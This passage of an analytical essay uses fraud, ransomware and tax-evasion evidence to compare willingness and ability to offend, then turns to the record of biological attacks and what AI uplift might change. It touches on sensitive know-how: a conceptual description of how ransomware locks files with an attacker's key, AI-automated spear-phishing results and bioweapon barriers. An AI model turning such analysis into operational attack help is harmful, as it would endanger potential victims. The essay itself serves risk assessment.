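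Most victims never complain to the FBI. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed more than 5,100 American adults and estimated that financial scams cost 15 million people, or 6% of adults, about $68 billion in 2025 (WICPA, *Americans lost $68B to scams in 2025, study finds*, 2026). That is 33 victims for every fraud complaint to the FBI. The loss estimate is rough because 6% of the sample is only about 300 people, and a few very large losses among them could change the total a lot. A Federal Reserve survey put losses from fraud that did not involve credit cards at $84 billion in 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

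The measured rate of fraud also depends on what a survey counts. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) found that 1.25% of adults had been victims of at least one of seven types of personal financial fraud in a year. Some of the difference between 1.25% and 6% may be real growth, but the two surveys covered different things.

Fraud is now nearly half of the crime measured by the national victim survey in England and Wales. ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11%, out of 9.7 million crimes in total. That is about one fraud for every 11 people aged 16 and over. Police recorded 512 homicides in the same year. ONS also estimates that 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss, and that victims recovered all their money in 2.1 million of those. Victims whose bank has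 already refunded them may see little point in calling the police, which is one reason to trust a survey over police records for fraud.

All these figures count victims or incidents, so they are of very little help in estimating how many people commit fraud. The 4.5 million frauds could be the work of 450,000 people who each committed ten, or of 4,500 full-time criminals, many of them in other countries, who each committed a thousand. Willingness would be a hundred times higher in the first case. To measure it, researchers have to observe people who have a chance to cheat and count how many do.

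### Danish tax returns

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Cheating takes the same skill in both cases, since the taxpayer only has to write down a smaller number. But the lie will almost certainly fail if an employer or bank has already reported the true figure.

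Most income in Denmark is of the first kind, so the overall rate of evasion was modest. Danes may be unusually honest, but the rate mainly reflects how rarely they could hope to get away with cheating.

People who report their own income may also differ from employees. For example, someone comfortable with bending rules might prefer to run a business. The letters threatening an audit avoid this problem because their recipients were chosen at random. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that a third party had reported, because people had not been able to cheat on it.

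Higher rewards had a weaker effect. When the tax rate on additional income is higher, a person saves more by hiding some of it. Kleven and colleagues studied points in the Danish tax schedule where that rate jumps. They found that higher rates increased evasion, but only a little compared with the increase in legal ways of reducing tax, which many people who wanted to pay less had available and used.

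### Pandemic loans

During the pandemic, the US government created a much larger opportunity to cheat. Its Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion to small businesses between April 2020 and May 2021, and borrowers who met the program's conditions did not have to repay their loans. Lenders had to do little to verify what applicants told them.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the loan records for four main signs of false applications: an unregistered business, several loans to businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay for the industry and area, and an employee count that differed from the one the borrower had given another relief program. Griffin (2022), in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* to a congressional subcommittee, reported that 1.41 million of the 11.5 million loans had at least one of these signs.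 The flagged loans were worth $64.2 billion. The researchers also found 938 loans for miscellaneous crop farming in downtown Chicago, each for exactly $20,000.

None of the signs proves fraud, and honest borrowers must account for some of the 1.41 million. But the signs miss many kinds of lie, and a somewhat broader search raised the total to $117.3 billion. Griffin has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that investigates financial fraud, but seven further measures pointed to the same lenders as the first four.

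The form was no easier to fill in during 2021 than in 2020, yet by the end of the program suspicious lending was four times its initial level. Much of the growth came through fintech lenders, which take applications online. Their share of loans rose from less than 5% in the first round to more than 80% in May 2021, and their loans were about 6.5 times as likely to look fraudulent as those from traditional lenders. Dishonest borrowers seem to have found the lenders that checked least. Online lending itself wasn't the problem, since two online lenders, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans.

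Borrowers who cheated probably learned from each other which lenders did little checking. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, found that suspicious loans spread over time between places whose residents had strong social ties, and that socially connected areas often used the same lenders. Knowing which lender to use is a kind of ability, so the number of people able to cheat did rise a little. But a friend can pass on that knowledge in a minute, so these people already belonged to the latent supply of those who could cheat with very modest effort.

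Fraudulent borrowers were very unlikely to be punished. By the time of Griffin's testimony in July 2022, prosecutors had brought charges over fewer than one in 10,000 of the suspicious loans, and the government was forgiving more than 90% of them. Suppose a borrower could take $20,000 with a one in 10,000 chance of a punishment as bad as losing $1 million. The expected punishment would be $100, so someone who cared only about money should have applied.

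Most of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States did not take a suspicious loan. Even if a different person had taken each one, only about one adult in 180 would have done so. The true share of offenders was probably lower, because some people applied many times and organized criminals could apply in other people's names. An inspector general's report linked an estimated $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, across several relief programs, to stolen Social Security numbers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly $80 billion in COVID relief fraud*. Some of those who did not commit fraud had never heard of the program or expected prosecutors to be much more active than they were.

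### Diplomats and parking tickets

Parking illegally is about as easy as an offense can be. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York also did not have to pay the fines, because they had diplomatic immunity. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they built up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets.

The city then gained the power to take away the diplomatic license plates of any car with three unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that unpaid tickets fell from 0.90 to 0.02 per diplomat per month, a drop of about 98%. Tickets still fell by about 97% when they counted paid ones too, so few diplomats had kept parking illegally and just paid the fines. Parking spaces in Manhattan were no easier to find, so the threat of losing the plates must explain most of the change.

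While there was no punishment, diplomats from different countries behaved very differently. Kuwait's averaged 249 unpaid tickets each a year, about one every working day, and Egypt's averaged 141. Twenty-two of the 149 missions averaged 0.0. A few of those had paid their fines, and some very small missions may have needed only the two free spaces that each country has at the UN. But the 22 also included Japan, with 47 diplomats, and the United Kingdom, with 31. If only the expected punishment mattered, we would expect nearly all diplomats to have parked illegally.

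Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to get more parking tickets in New York. Those from a country with as little corruption as Norway got about 80% fewer tickets than those from a country as corrupt as Nigeria. The result held when Fisman and Miguel took national income into account, so it doesn't seem to be because rich countries can afford more parking. The pattern also held for tickets at night and far from the UN, when the diplomats were probably not at work.

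Diplomats got more parking tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was especially large for those from countries with little corruption. They had presumably seen that nothing happened to colleagues who parked illegally. People may therefore be less willing to do something when they first become able to do it than they will be a few years later.

### People who return the money

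The strongest evidence for conscience comes from people who could have kept money but gave it back. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, said someone must have dropped it in the street, and left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent and held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

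Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. They did so even more often when wallets held $94.15, a larger sum tested in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland.

| Money in the wallet | Share of wallets that employees reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Few people expected this. On average, 279 leading academic economists predicted that 69% of Americans would report the wallet without money and 66% would report the one with $94.15. Members of the public predicted a much steeper fall, from 73% to 55%.

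Cohn and colleagues found little support for selfish explanations. Security cameras and witnesses didn't meaningfully change the effect of the money, and employees who reported a wallet returned more than 98% of the cash. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was useful only to its owner, so concern for the owner explains part of the honesty. The researchers think the rest comes from not wanting to feel like a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

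A larger reward can therefore make an offense less attractive to some people, because the offense also feels worse. This makes it hard to estimate willingness from rewards alone. But the sums were small, and someone who would return $94 might keep $94,000. Also, many employees who failed to report an empty wallet were probably lazy or busy rather than dishonest.

Rare crimes depend more on the few most dishonest people than on the average person. In the three countries, 28% of employees did not report the wallets with the most money. If one employee in a thousand would keep the wallet and use the owner's details to steal from him, the experiment could not have distinguished that person from any other employee who failed to send an email. At that rate, a country with 50 million adults would have 50,000 potential fraudsters.

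### Why ransomware took so long

Ransomware is a major criminal industry today, but the idea is decades old. In December 1989, a biologist named Joseph Popp mailed about 20,000 floppy disks that supposedly contained information about AIDS. After a victim restarted the computer 90 times, a program on the disk scrambled the names of the files and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama.

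Popp's scheme had two flaws. The program contained everything needed to reverse the damage, so experts soon produced a free repair tool. The scheme also relied on a post office box, which can be traced to whoever rents it. Police found Popp, but a British court ruled him unfit to stand trial.

*Cryptovirology* (1996), by the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung, described a solution to the technical flaw. It uses a pair of keys, one that can only lock data and one that can unlock it. The attacker puts the locking key in the malicious program and keeps the other. On the victim's computer, the program generates a random key, scrambles the files with it, locks that random key with the attacker's key and deletes the unlocked copy. Only the attacker can then recover the files, because studying the program doesn't reveal the unlocking key. Young and Yung published the method as a warning, along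 with possible defenses.

Their article was public, and criminals were using similar methods by the mid-2000s, but ransomware stayed a fairly small problem until the 2010s. Collecting ransoms was a serious obstacle. A million dollars in $100 bills weighs ten kilograms, and someone has to pick it up. Banks can trace or reverse a transfer. Many early gangs used prepaid vouchers, but these are impractical for large sums. In 1992, Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache had pointed out in *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes* that untraceable digital cash would solve the same problem for kidnappers.

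Bitcoin appeared in 2009. CryptoLocker, the first hugely successful modern ransomware, followed in September 2013 and let victims pay in bitcoin or with vouchers. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, by Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, traced at least $12.8 million in payments to 35 types of ransomware between 2013 and mid-2017. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware gangs received about $1.25 billion in 2023 alone. The first figure is a minimum and the two were calculated with different methods, but the increase is far too large to be explained by those differences.

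Researchers disagree about how much of this growth is due to cryptocurrency. In *The Ransomware Problem Is a Bitcoin Problem* (2021), the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver attributed nearly all of it to cryptocurrency, arguing that no other payment method can handle ransoms of millions of dollars. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from government and industry, also tied the growth closely to cryptocurrency in a 2021 report. But it gave weight to other causes, including countries that shelter the gangs and programmers who rent their ransomware to less skilled criminals.

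The timing suggests that ransomware needed a payment method like Bitcoin to reach its present size, but that this was not enough. Bitcoin existed for four years before CryptoLocker, which also depended on a large network of computers that criminals had already hijacked. The biggest ransoms came later, when gangs turned from home users to companies. Renting out ransomware also reduced the skill attackers needed. Because the skill required changed along with the reward, this history is a less clean natural experiment than the parking tickets.

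Even so, the method Young and Yung published went mostly unused for 17 years, until CryptoLocker. Anyone who judged the danger of ransomware by its base rate in 2010 would have greatly underestimated it, even if they knew how many programmers could write it.

Cryptocurrency now helps with much simpler crimes. The FBI received 181,565 complaints involving it in 2025, with losses of $11.3 billion, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). That is more than half of all reported losses from internet crime. Some of these criminals would have taken the money another way without cryptocurrency, so the total doesn't measure how much crime cryptocurrency causes.

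### AI in the hands of willing fraudsters

AI, by contrast, has quickly improved the tools for fraud, while the rewards and punishments have stayed roughly the same. Plenty of people are already willing to use these tools.

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 report. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That was 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Criminals used AI to make fake profiles, identity documents, copies of people's voices, and videos of public figures or relatives. The average loss was about $40,000, almost the same as for fraud complaints in general, so there is no sign that scammers who use AI take more from each victim.

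The FBI says it may be undercounting AI-assisted fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. It almost certainly is, because a victim may recognize a fake video afterwards but can't tell whether a scammer used a chatbot to write a convincing email. Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams, and the FBI linked $632 million of that to AI. The true amount could be several times as much.

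The totals avoid this problem because they include AI-assisted fraud whether or not anyone noticed the AI, and their trends show no obvious break so far. Reported losses rose 26% in 2025, after rising 33% in 2024. They rose more in 2022, by nearly 50%, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. Complaints about phishing fell slightly, from 193,407 in 2024 to 191,561 in 2025. But these counts may miss some of the more effective phishing if victims don't notice it, or if they report the resulting theft under another heading.

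Fraud has also grown in England and Wales. The ONS estimates that incidents rose by about 40%, from 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 to 4.5 million in the year to June 2026. Better tools could be part of the reason, but the survey doesn't record which tools criminals used.

### What phishing trials measured

Controlled trials can isolate the effect of AI on a single step. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. Spear phishing means writing a message for one particular person. An AI system searched the internet for information about each volunteer, then wrote and sent an email using what it found. The trial compared this automated method with three others.

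| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic spam, for comparison | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for AI alone could be between about 35% and 72%. The trial was too small to show that AI equals experts, but personal emails from either clearly did better than generic ones. In an earlier trial with 112 people, by several of the same researchers, GPT-4's emails did worse than emails that people wrote using a careful set of rules. AI seems to have caught up with human writers in about a year.

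This system would save an expert phisher time but would not make the emails more persuasive, since both got 54% of recipients to click. Suppose that one click in 50 leads to a theft of $500, and that an expert whose time is worth $40 an hour needs half an hour to research and write each email. A personal email then brings in $5.40 on average but costs $20, while generic spam brings in $1.20 and costs almost nothing. A criminal will therefore send spam to ordinary people and save personal emails for the rich. If AI writes the personal email for ten cents, the average profit is $5.30, and it becomes worthwhile to send personal emails to millions more people.

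In a similar calculation, Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. That estimate comes from a model, unlike the click rates, which come from an experiment. Even after a click, the victim must still enter a password or send money, the bank may block the payment, and someone has to move the proceeds.

Results also vary with the audience and the message. In 2025, Heiding and Reuters tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. No group received human-written emails, so the test shows that AI-written emails can work but doesn't measure uplift.

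Voice cloning removes more of a skill barrier. Very few people can imitate a stranger's grandson on the telephone, but software can now copy a voice from a short recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played recordings to volunteers, who thought that a clone and the real person were the same speaker about 80% of the time. They recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers knew they were in an experiment, so a frightened grandparent might do worse, but a grandparent could also hang up and call the grandson.

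Forecasts are much more dramatic than these measurements. In 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, or growth of about a third each year. The starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023, and the FBI's total for 2025 was almost exactly on Deloitte's path. That match is weak evidence that AI is driving the growth, because losses were growing about as fast before criminals had generative AI.

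AI has probably had a limited effect on total fraud so far because criminals were seldom short of messages and could already send millions for almost nothing. A tool that also held long conversations with victims, opened bank accounts and moved the money would affect more of the steps that take them time.

### What carries over to mass violence

The findings about payment apply least directly to massacres, which usually make no money. But ransomware also shows that a method can go unused because of a problem unrelated to carrying out the attack. Criminals had trouble collecting the ransom, and a terrorist group might avoid a virus because it would kill the group's own supporters. If someone solved that problem, more groups might be willing to use a method they had long been able to learn.

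Punishment deters attackers who expect to die less reliably than it deters diplomats who could lose their license plates. The Danish result is more useful here because employers' reports prevent tax evasion by making the attempt fail. A check that stops an attacker from getting materials works the same way, whatever his motives.

The differences between diplomats are a reason not to assume that one group is as willing to break rules as another. The diplomats had similar jobs in the same city and the same immunity, yet they ranged from no tickets to 249 a year. Biologists and members of the public differ in far more ways, so the biologists' record could be a very poor guide to what the public would do with the same skills. The diplomats' records can't show whether biologists or the public would be more dangerous.

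Fraud provides little evidence about people who have never been able to act. AI has mostly reached people who were already committing fraud, and its clearest measured benefit is that they can do more in an hour. That benefit would not help someone who plans a single massacre. AI would increase the danger of massacres mainly by helping people who had tried and failed or had never started, and fraud statistics don't separate such people from experienced criminals.

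A single biological attack could be a catastrophe, whereas fraud does serious damage only when many people commit it. It is therefore only partly reassuring that most people pass up easy money and that far more would refuse to kill. Suppose people were 100,000 times less willing to attempt a massacre than to take out a suspicious pandemic loan. If a tool gave ten million people the ability to carry one out, there would still be about one attempt every two years, though no survey could detect willingness that low.

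## What the record of biological attacks shows

Biological attacks have been so rare that most of the evidence comes from failed or abandoned plots. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001), a study for the US National Defense University, Carus looked into 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century. He could confirm 180, not counting secret government operations.

| What happened | Terrorists | Criminals | Motive unclear | Total |
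|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained an agent and used it or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Obtained an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes. The rest include only 14 terrorist cases in a hundred years. In eight of these, the group obtained an agent, and in five it used one or tried to, but Carus could verify that people fell ill in only one. In that case, the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, sickened an estimated 751 people in 1984 to keep them from voting in a local election. About 45 went to the hospital, and nobody died.

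Most of the groups that showed a real interest obtained an agent, but hardly any did harm with it, which suggests that using an agent was difficult. However, only 14 groups showed such an interest. Other groups may have held back out of restraint, or they may have decided that the work was too hard before they left any trace of interest.

Criminals used biological agents more often than terrorists, usually to kill or frighten particular people. One was a Japanese doctor who allegedly infected colleagues and patients because he was angry about how he had been treated during his training. Four of the confirmed terrorist cases aimed at mass murder, but none of the criminal ones did. Some people who were able to harm a few victims with a disease therefore had no wish to harm thousands. Carus concludes that the people who wanted mass casualties lacked the ability to cause them.

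### Plots since 1990

The main public list for recent decades is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database, kept at the University of Maryland. Righetti counts 581 attempts in it to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 130 attempts to obtain biological agents, 26 (20%) succeeded, including 10 of the 48 by individuals.

Righetti's count of plots that "succeeded" probably includes failed attempts. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), the database team's own report, describes a slightly later version of the database with 593 events. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those involved biological agents. These numbers are so close to Righetti's that he probably counted attempted attacks too. If so, 20% is the share of biological plots in which someone tried to use a weapon, whether or not it worked.

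By the same count, plotters reached that stage in about half of the non-biological cases. People who start on a biological weapon seem much less likely to get as far as an attack. They may get stuck, switch to something easier or attract police attention, but the percentages alone don't show which of these explains the difference.

Few of the biological plots were technically ambitious. About half involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and can't spread from person to person. According to Binder, the database contains no attacks or attempted attacks with any other biological agent since 2011. The sophisticated cases he knows of were all crimes involving insiders.

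Plots involving any of the four kinds of weapon have become less common since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Meanwhile, American universities have kept training thousands of biologists a year. If a shortage of trained people had been the main limit on plots, we might have expected their number to rise slowly. But this is weak evidence, because more than three-quarters of the events involved chemicals and governments paid far more attention to terrorism after 2001.

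Binder traces most of the peaks in the yearly count to a few organizations: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. One large group's plans can therefore affect the count more than the number of people with the skill does.

### What public lists miss

Both surveys rely on public sources, which miss many attempts. If some of the specialists who spoke to Righetti are right, the number of Americans who intend to use ricin each year is more than thirty times the figure from public sources.

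Part of the reason is that local police in the United States don't have to report ideological crimes they stop, and may prefer to keep them quiet. Some governments also publish much less than others. The database lists 24 events in China over 35 years, and 22 of them come from a single announcement about one group in 1998.

The count also depends on which motives qualify. The main database leaves out crimes with no ideological element, including four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012. Binder's team has begun a separate list of such crimes, mostly from 2014 to 2023. About 20 of the 71 entries so far involve ricin. That is more than twice the eight incidents Righetti found for the whole century, although some of the 20 took place outside the United States.

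When the public record misses attempts, people look more restrained than they are. If more than ten Americans a year intend to use ricin and almost none of them hurts anyone, something other than conscience is stopping them. They may lack the skill, give up or get caught. If the public figure is nearly complete, hardly anyone wants to try. The specialists' figure may include people who only talked about using ricin. But even ten people a year would be only one in 25 million American adults.

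The lists contain little information about how skilled the attackers were. Binder knows the education of only 148 of the 541 people in a companion database, of whom 54 had some postgraduate education. That share is probably too high, since a reporter is more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one. Twelve individuals in the database killed at least five people each, all for criminal reasons, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Evidently a person doesn't need to be a scientist to kill several people with a poison, but these cases are weak evidence about how hard it would be to start an epidemic.

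### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what happens when a group has both the will and the money. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction.

*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, draws on interviews with members of the cult, some of them on death row. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, conducted the interviews, and Bleek had worked on the early stages of that project. The head of the cult's biological program had trained in veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

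The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 it released large amounts of liquid near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, and nobody fell ill. A member who fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult tried again with anthrax and harmed no one. Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had organisms able to cause harm, and that it would have faced several other obstacles if it had.

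The police didn't know what the cult was working on and did little to stop it. When neighbors complained about a foul smell in 1993, officers took samples but didn't have them tested until after the cult had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult's fear of the police hindered its work more. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it thought investigators would trace a purchase, and in 1990 it dismantled its weapons facilities after the police arrested three leaders over a land deal.

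Aum's inner circle had no moral qualms, had enough money and wasn't under police investigation, so its failure is strong evidence that biological attacks are difficult. Danzig thought the cult failed with biological weapons because making them takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Asahara thought Americans exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

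But Aum was also incompetent. Its members researched earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and they began mass production without checking that what they were producing was dangerous. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent.

Aum's beliefs may help explain its bungling, since a group that believes its leader can foresee the apocalypse may also be bad at noticing when an experiment has failed. If so, Aum fits Amodei's idea that the people most willing to kill on this scale tend to be less able to do it. But Aum's failures are less reassuring if a similar group could in future ask a competent outsider, or an AI system, to check its work.

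### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had money and recruits and were willing to kill civilians, yet neither carried out a major biological attack. According to Righetti, both steered their scientists toward chemical weapons or anthrax and away from diseases that spread from person to person. Anthrax is also hard to use, as Aum had found, so ease alone can't explain that preference. A contagious disease could have spread to the groups' own supporters.

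They also had cheaper ways to kill. Righetti cites estimates that the September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda about $900,000 in today's money, out of an annual income of about $30 million. Al-Qaeda at first thought even that plan seemed too large and complicated. A group that hesitates over hijacking several aircraft at once is unlikely to favor a scientific project that may produce nothing.

The Islamic State caused a surge in attacks with unconventional weapons between 2014 and 2017, but Binder found very little sign that insurgent groups seriously pursued biological weapons. He attributes this to their limited technical resources and thinks they may also have considered such weapons less useful.

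Plotters seem to compare weapons and change their minds. Of 32 known abandoned CBRN plots, Binder could confirm that 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. The true number is probably higher, because records of someone who briefly considered a biological weapon and then bought a gun will mention only the gun. In Sydney in 2017, a cell working for the Islamic State dropped an early plan for a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell went back to chemicals, and the police then caught it.

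A group that chooses a bomb over a virus shows restraint in the sense that it has a better option, but the bomb is better partly because the virus is so difficult. Suppose a group would need a month to prepare a bombing and three years to prepare a biological attack with a small chance of success. If a new tool cut the three years to three months, the biological attack would look more attractive. The group would still have to worry about infecting its own side, however much its laboratory skills improved.

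### The 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters were apparently sent by someone who already knew how to work with anthrax. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, but he died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence against him. If the FBI was right, one insider killed five people with anthrax, which a cult with 10,000 members had tried and failed to use as a weapon.

These are the only two efforts outside governments that Bleek knows of to make and spread anthrax or any other airborne biological weapon. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are what we would expect if experience matters more than money or the number of people involved. But an insider also has a laboratory, the materials and a good reason to be there, and someone could learn everything Ivins knew without gaining any of these.

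The letters are also a reason not to rely on the good character of experts. If 1,000 Americans had the necessary skill and access throughout the past forty years, one attacker among them works out to a yearly rate per person of between a third and a half of the national homicide rate.

### Unwritten laboratory skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, makes the most developed argument that biological attacks are rare because they are hard. She argues that the main obstacle is knowledge, much of which can't be learned from documents. Expertise in the peaceful uses of biology doesn't easily become expertise in weapons, according to the university's summary of her views (2024).

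Researchers call this unwritten skill tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, the second part of Olvera's series, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching an expert and then failing many times under supervision. A written procedure leaves out much of what experts would notice or do without thinking.

Ouagrham-Gormley extends the argument from individuals to organizations. According to a review of her book from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, she separates conditions inside a weapons program, such as how managers organize the work, from the politics around it. A program can hire good scientists and still fail if they don't share what they know. That could be a particular problem for a terrorist group, whose members must tell each other as little as possible to maintain secrecy.

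Governments have also had trouble developing biological weapons. Righetti cites estimates from her book that Iraq spent $80 million on them and the Soviet Union $35 billion. But governments wanted weapons that soldiers could store and use in a war. The Rajneeshees did not need such weapons to make 751 people ill, so military programs may make a smaller attack look harder than it would be.

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about how much tacit knowledge still matters. Some had watched new students take months to carry out a procedure, even with help. Others said that the best-known examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, that standard methods have become simpler since then, and that some beginners learn quickly. In 2018 the US National Academies concluded that a person with fairly common laboratory skills could recreate known viruses.

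AI systems now answer questions that virologists thought only people in their field could answer, so some of the knowledge was less hidden than they believed. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. Knowing the answer to a question is also different from having practiced the work, and controlled trials with novices can measure that difference directly.

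The need for tacit knowledge is a good explanation for why outsiders fail, but a weaker one for why insiders don't attack, because they have spent years acquiring that knowledge. If, as Ouagrham-Gormley argues, ordinary biologists lack the particular skills a weapon needs, then most of them are outsiders too, and their peaceful record is little evidence about their willingness to attack. Otherwise, it is evidence of a great deal of restraint.

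### Weapons that suit few goals

The main argument for restraint comes from Olvera's interviews with people who have worked in laboratories for decades. She points out that nobody can aim or time a virus, which matters because most political violence has a purpose beyond killing. A group that wants a government to withdraw its troops has to be able to stop the violence when the troops leave, and it couldn't call off an epidemic.

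The motives in Carus's survey fit this argument. Some of the terrorists wanted to kill as many people as possible, including a small group, R.I.S.E., that hoped to wipe out most of humanity and start again. Other attackers wanted secrecy. A murderer could hope that a death from disease would look natural, and the Rajneeshees needed their victims to think they had ordinary food poisoning. Terrorists who want the world to know what they did and why have little use for a weapon whose effects look like ordinary illness.

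The argument that a bomb would serve attackers better is weakest for people acting alone. Righetti reports the view that they may be more willing to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer allies to protect. Some may even want an epidemic because it would be new and shocking, though such people are rare.

Olvera adds that AI also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier to plan. If every method becomes easier by the same amount, someone choosing between them has no new reason to prefer biology. But AI may help more with biology. Bombs are already fairly simple, so AI has less room to make them easier, whereas a biological weapon might go from impossible to merely hard. And someone who wants to kill most of humanity would not choose a bomb, however easy it became.

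The people Olvera interviewed think biological weapons are rare both because they are hard to make and because they are bad weapons. Each reason strengthens the other, since few people will spend years learning to make something that wouldn't serve their purpose. Removing one obstacle might therefore have less effect than removing both.

Practitioners know a great deal about how experiments fail, but working in a laboratory doesn't teach them what terrorists want. Olvera warns that advocacy groups, which do much of the public writing on the subject, have incentives to dwell on the worst case.

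### How many Americans are able

Two specialists, Matt Sharkey and Michael Montague, estimated for Olvera how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. Their totals were 6,000 to 10,000 and 40 to 70. A step-by-step comparison of their assumptions shows that most of the gap comes from something other than disagreement about how rare the skill is.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 100,000 people in universities | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry |
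| Left after requiring skill and equipment | 6,000 to 10,000 | 4,000 to 7,000 |
| Left after requiring long, unsupervised access to a laboratory | did not apply this step | 40 to 70 |

Before the last step, the two estimates are quite close. Montague assumes that a smaller share of people have the practical knowledge, but his larger starting group nearly makes up for it. Sharkey thinks that including industry would multiply his figure by 1.5 to 3, which would widen the gap to a factor of about three. The remaining factor of 100 comes from Montague's assumption that only one person in a hundred could work alone for hundreds of days without anyone noticing. Applying that assumption to Sharkey's university figure would reduce it to between 60 and 100. None of these percentages comes from a survey.

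Montague's total may be too low even if each of his percentages is right. He multiplies them as if skill and equipment were unrelated, but people with the practical knowledge probably tend to work in laboratories with the right equipment. If all of them did, his total would be 400 to 700.

Both estimates therefore imply that thousands of Americans have the skill and equipment, but they differ in whether they count those people as part of the latent supply. Sharkey thinks these people could act but don't, so restraint is the main reason attacks are rare. Montague thinks they have the knowledge, but nearly all of them would first have to escape their colleagues' attention.

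In Montague's calculation, one person in ten has the practical knowledge, so a tool that taught it perfectly could increase his total at most tenfold, to between 400 and 700. The newly skilled people would still need equipment and privacy. A tool that shortened the work might matter as much, because a few weeks alone in a laboratory are easier to arrange than a year.

Neither man counted people outside laboratories, who make up most of the larger worldwide estimates. They have no colleagues to notice them, but they also lack a laboratory, materials and an experienced person to correct their mistakes. If they could overcome those obstacles, the supervision that makes Montague's figure so small would not apply to them.

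## What controlled trials of AI help can measure

Researchers can directly test what an outsider could do with AI help, which the record of past attacks can't show because that help did not exist at the time. They give volunteers a task, let a randomly chosen group use an AI system, and limit the others to ordinary tools such as a search engine. Since only chance decides who gets the AI, a large difference between the groups' results is probably due to the AI.

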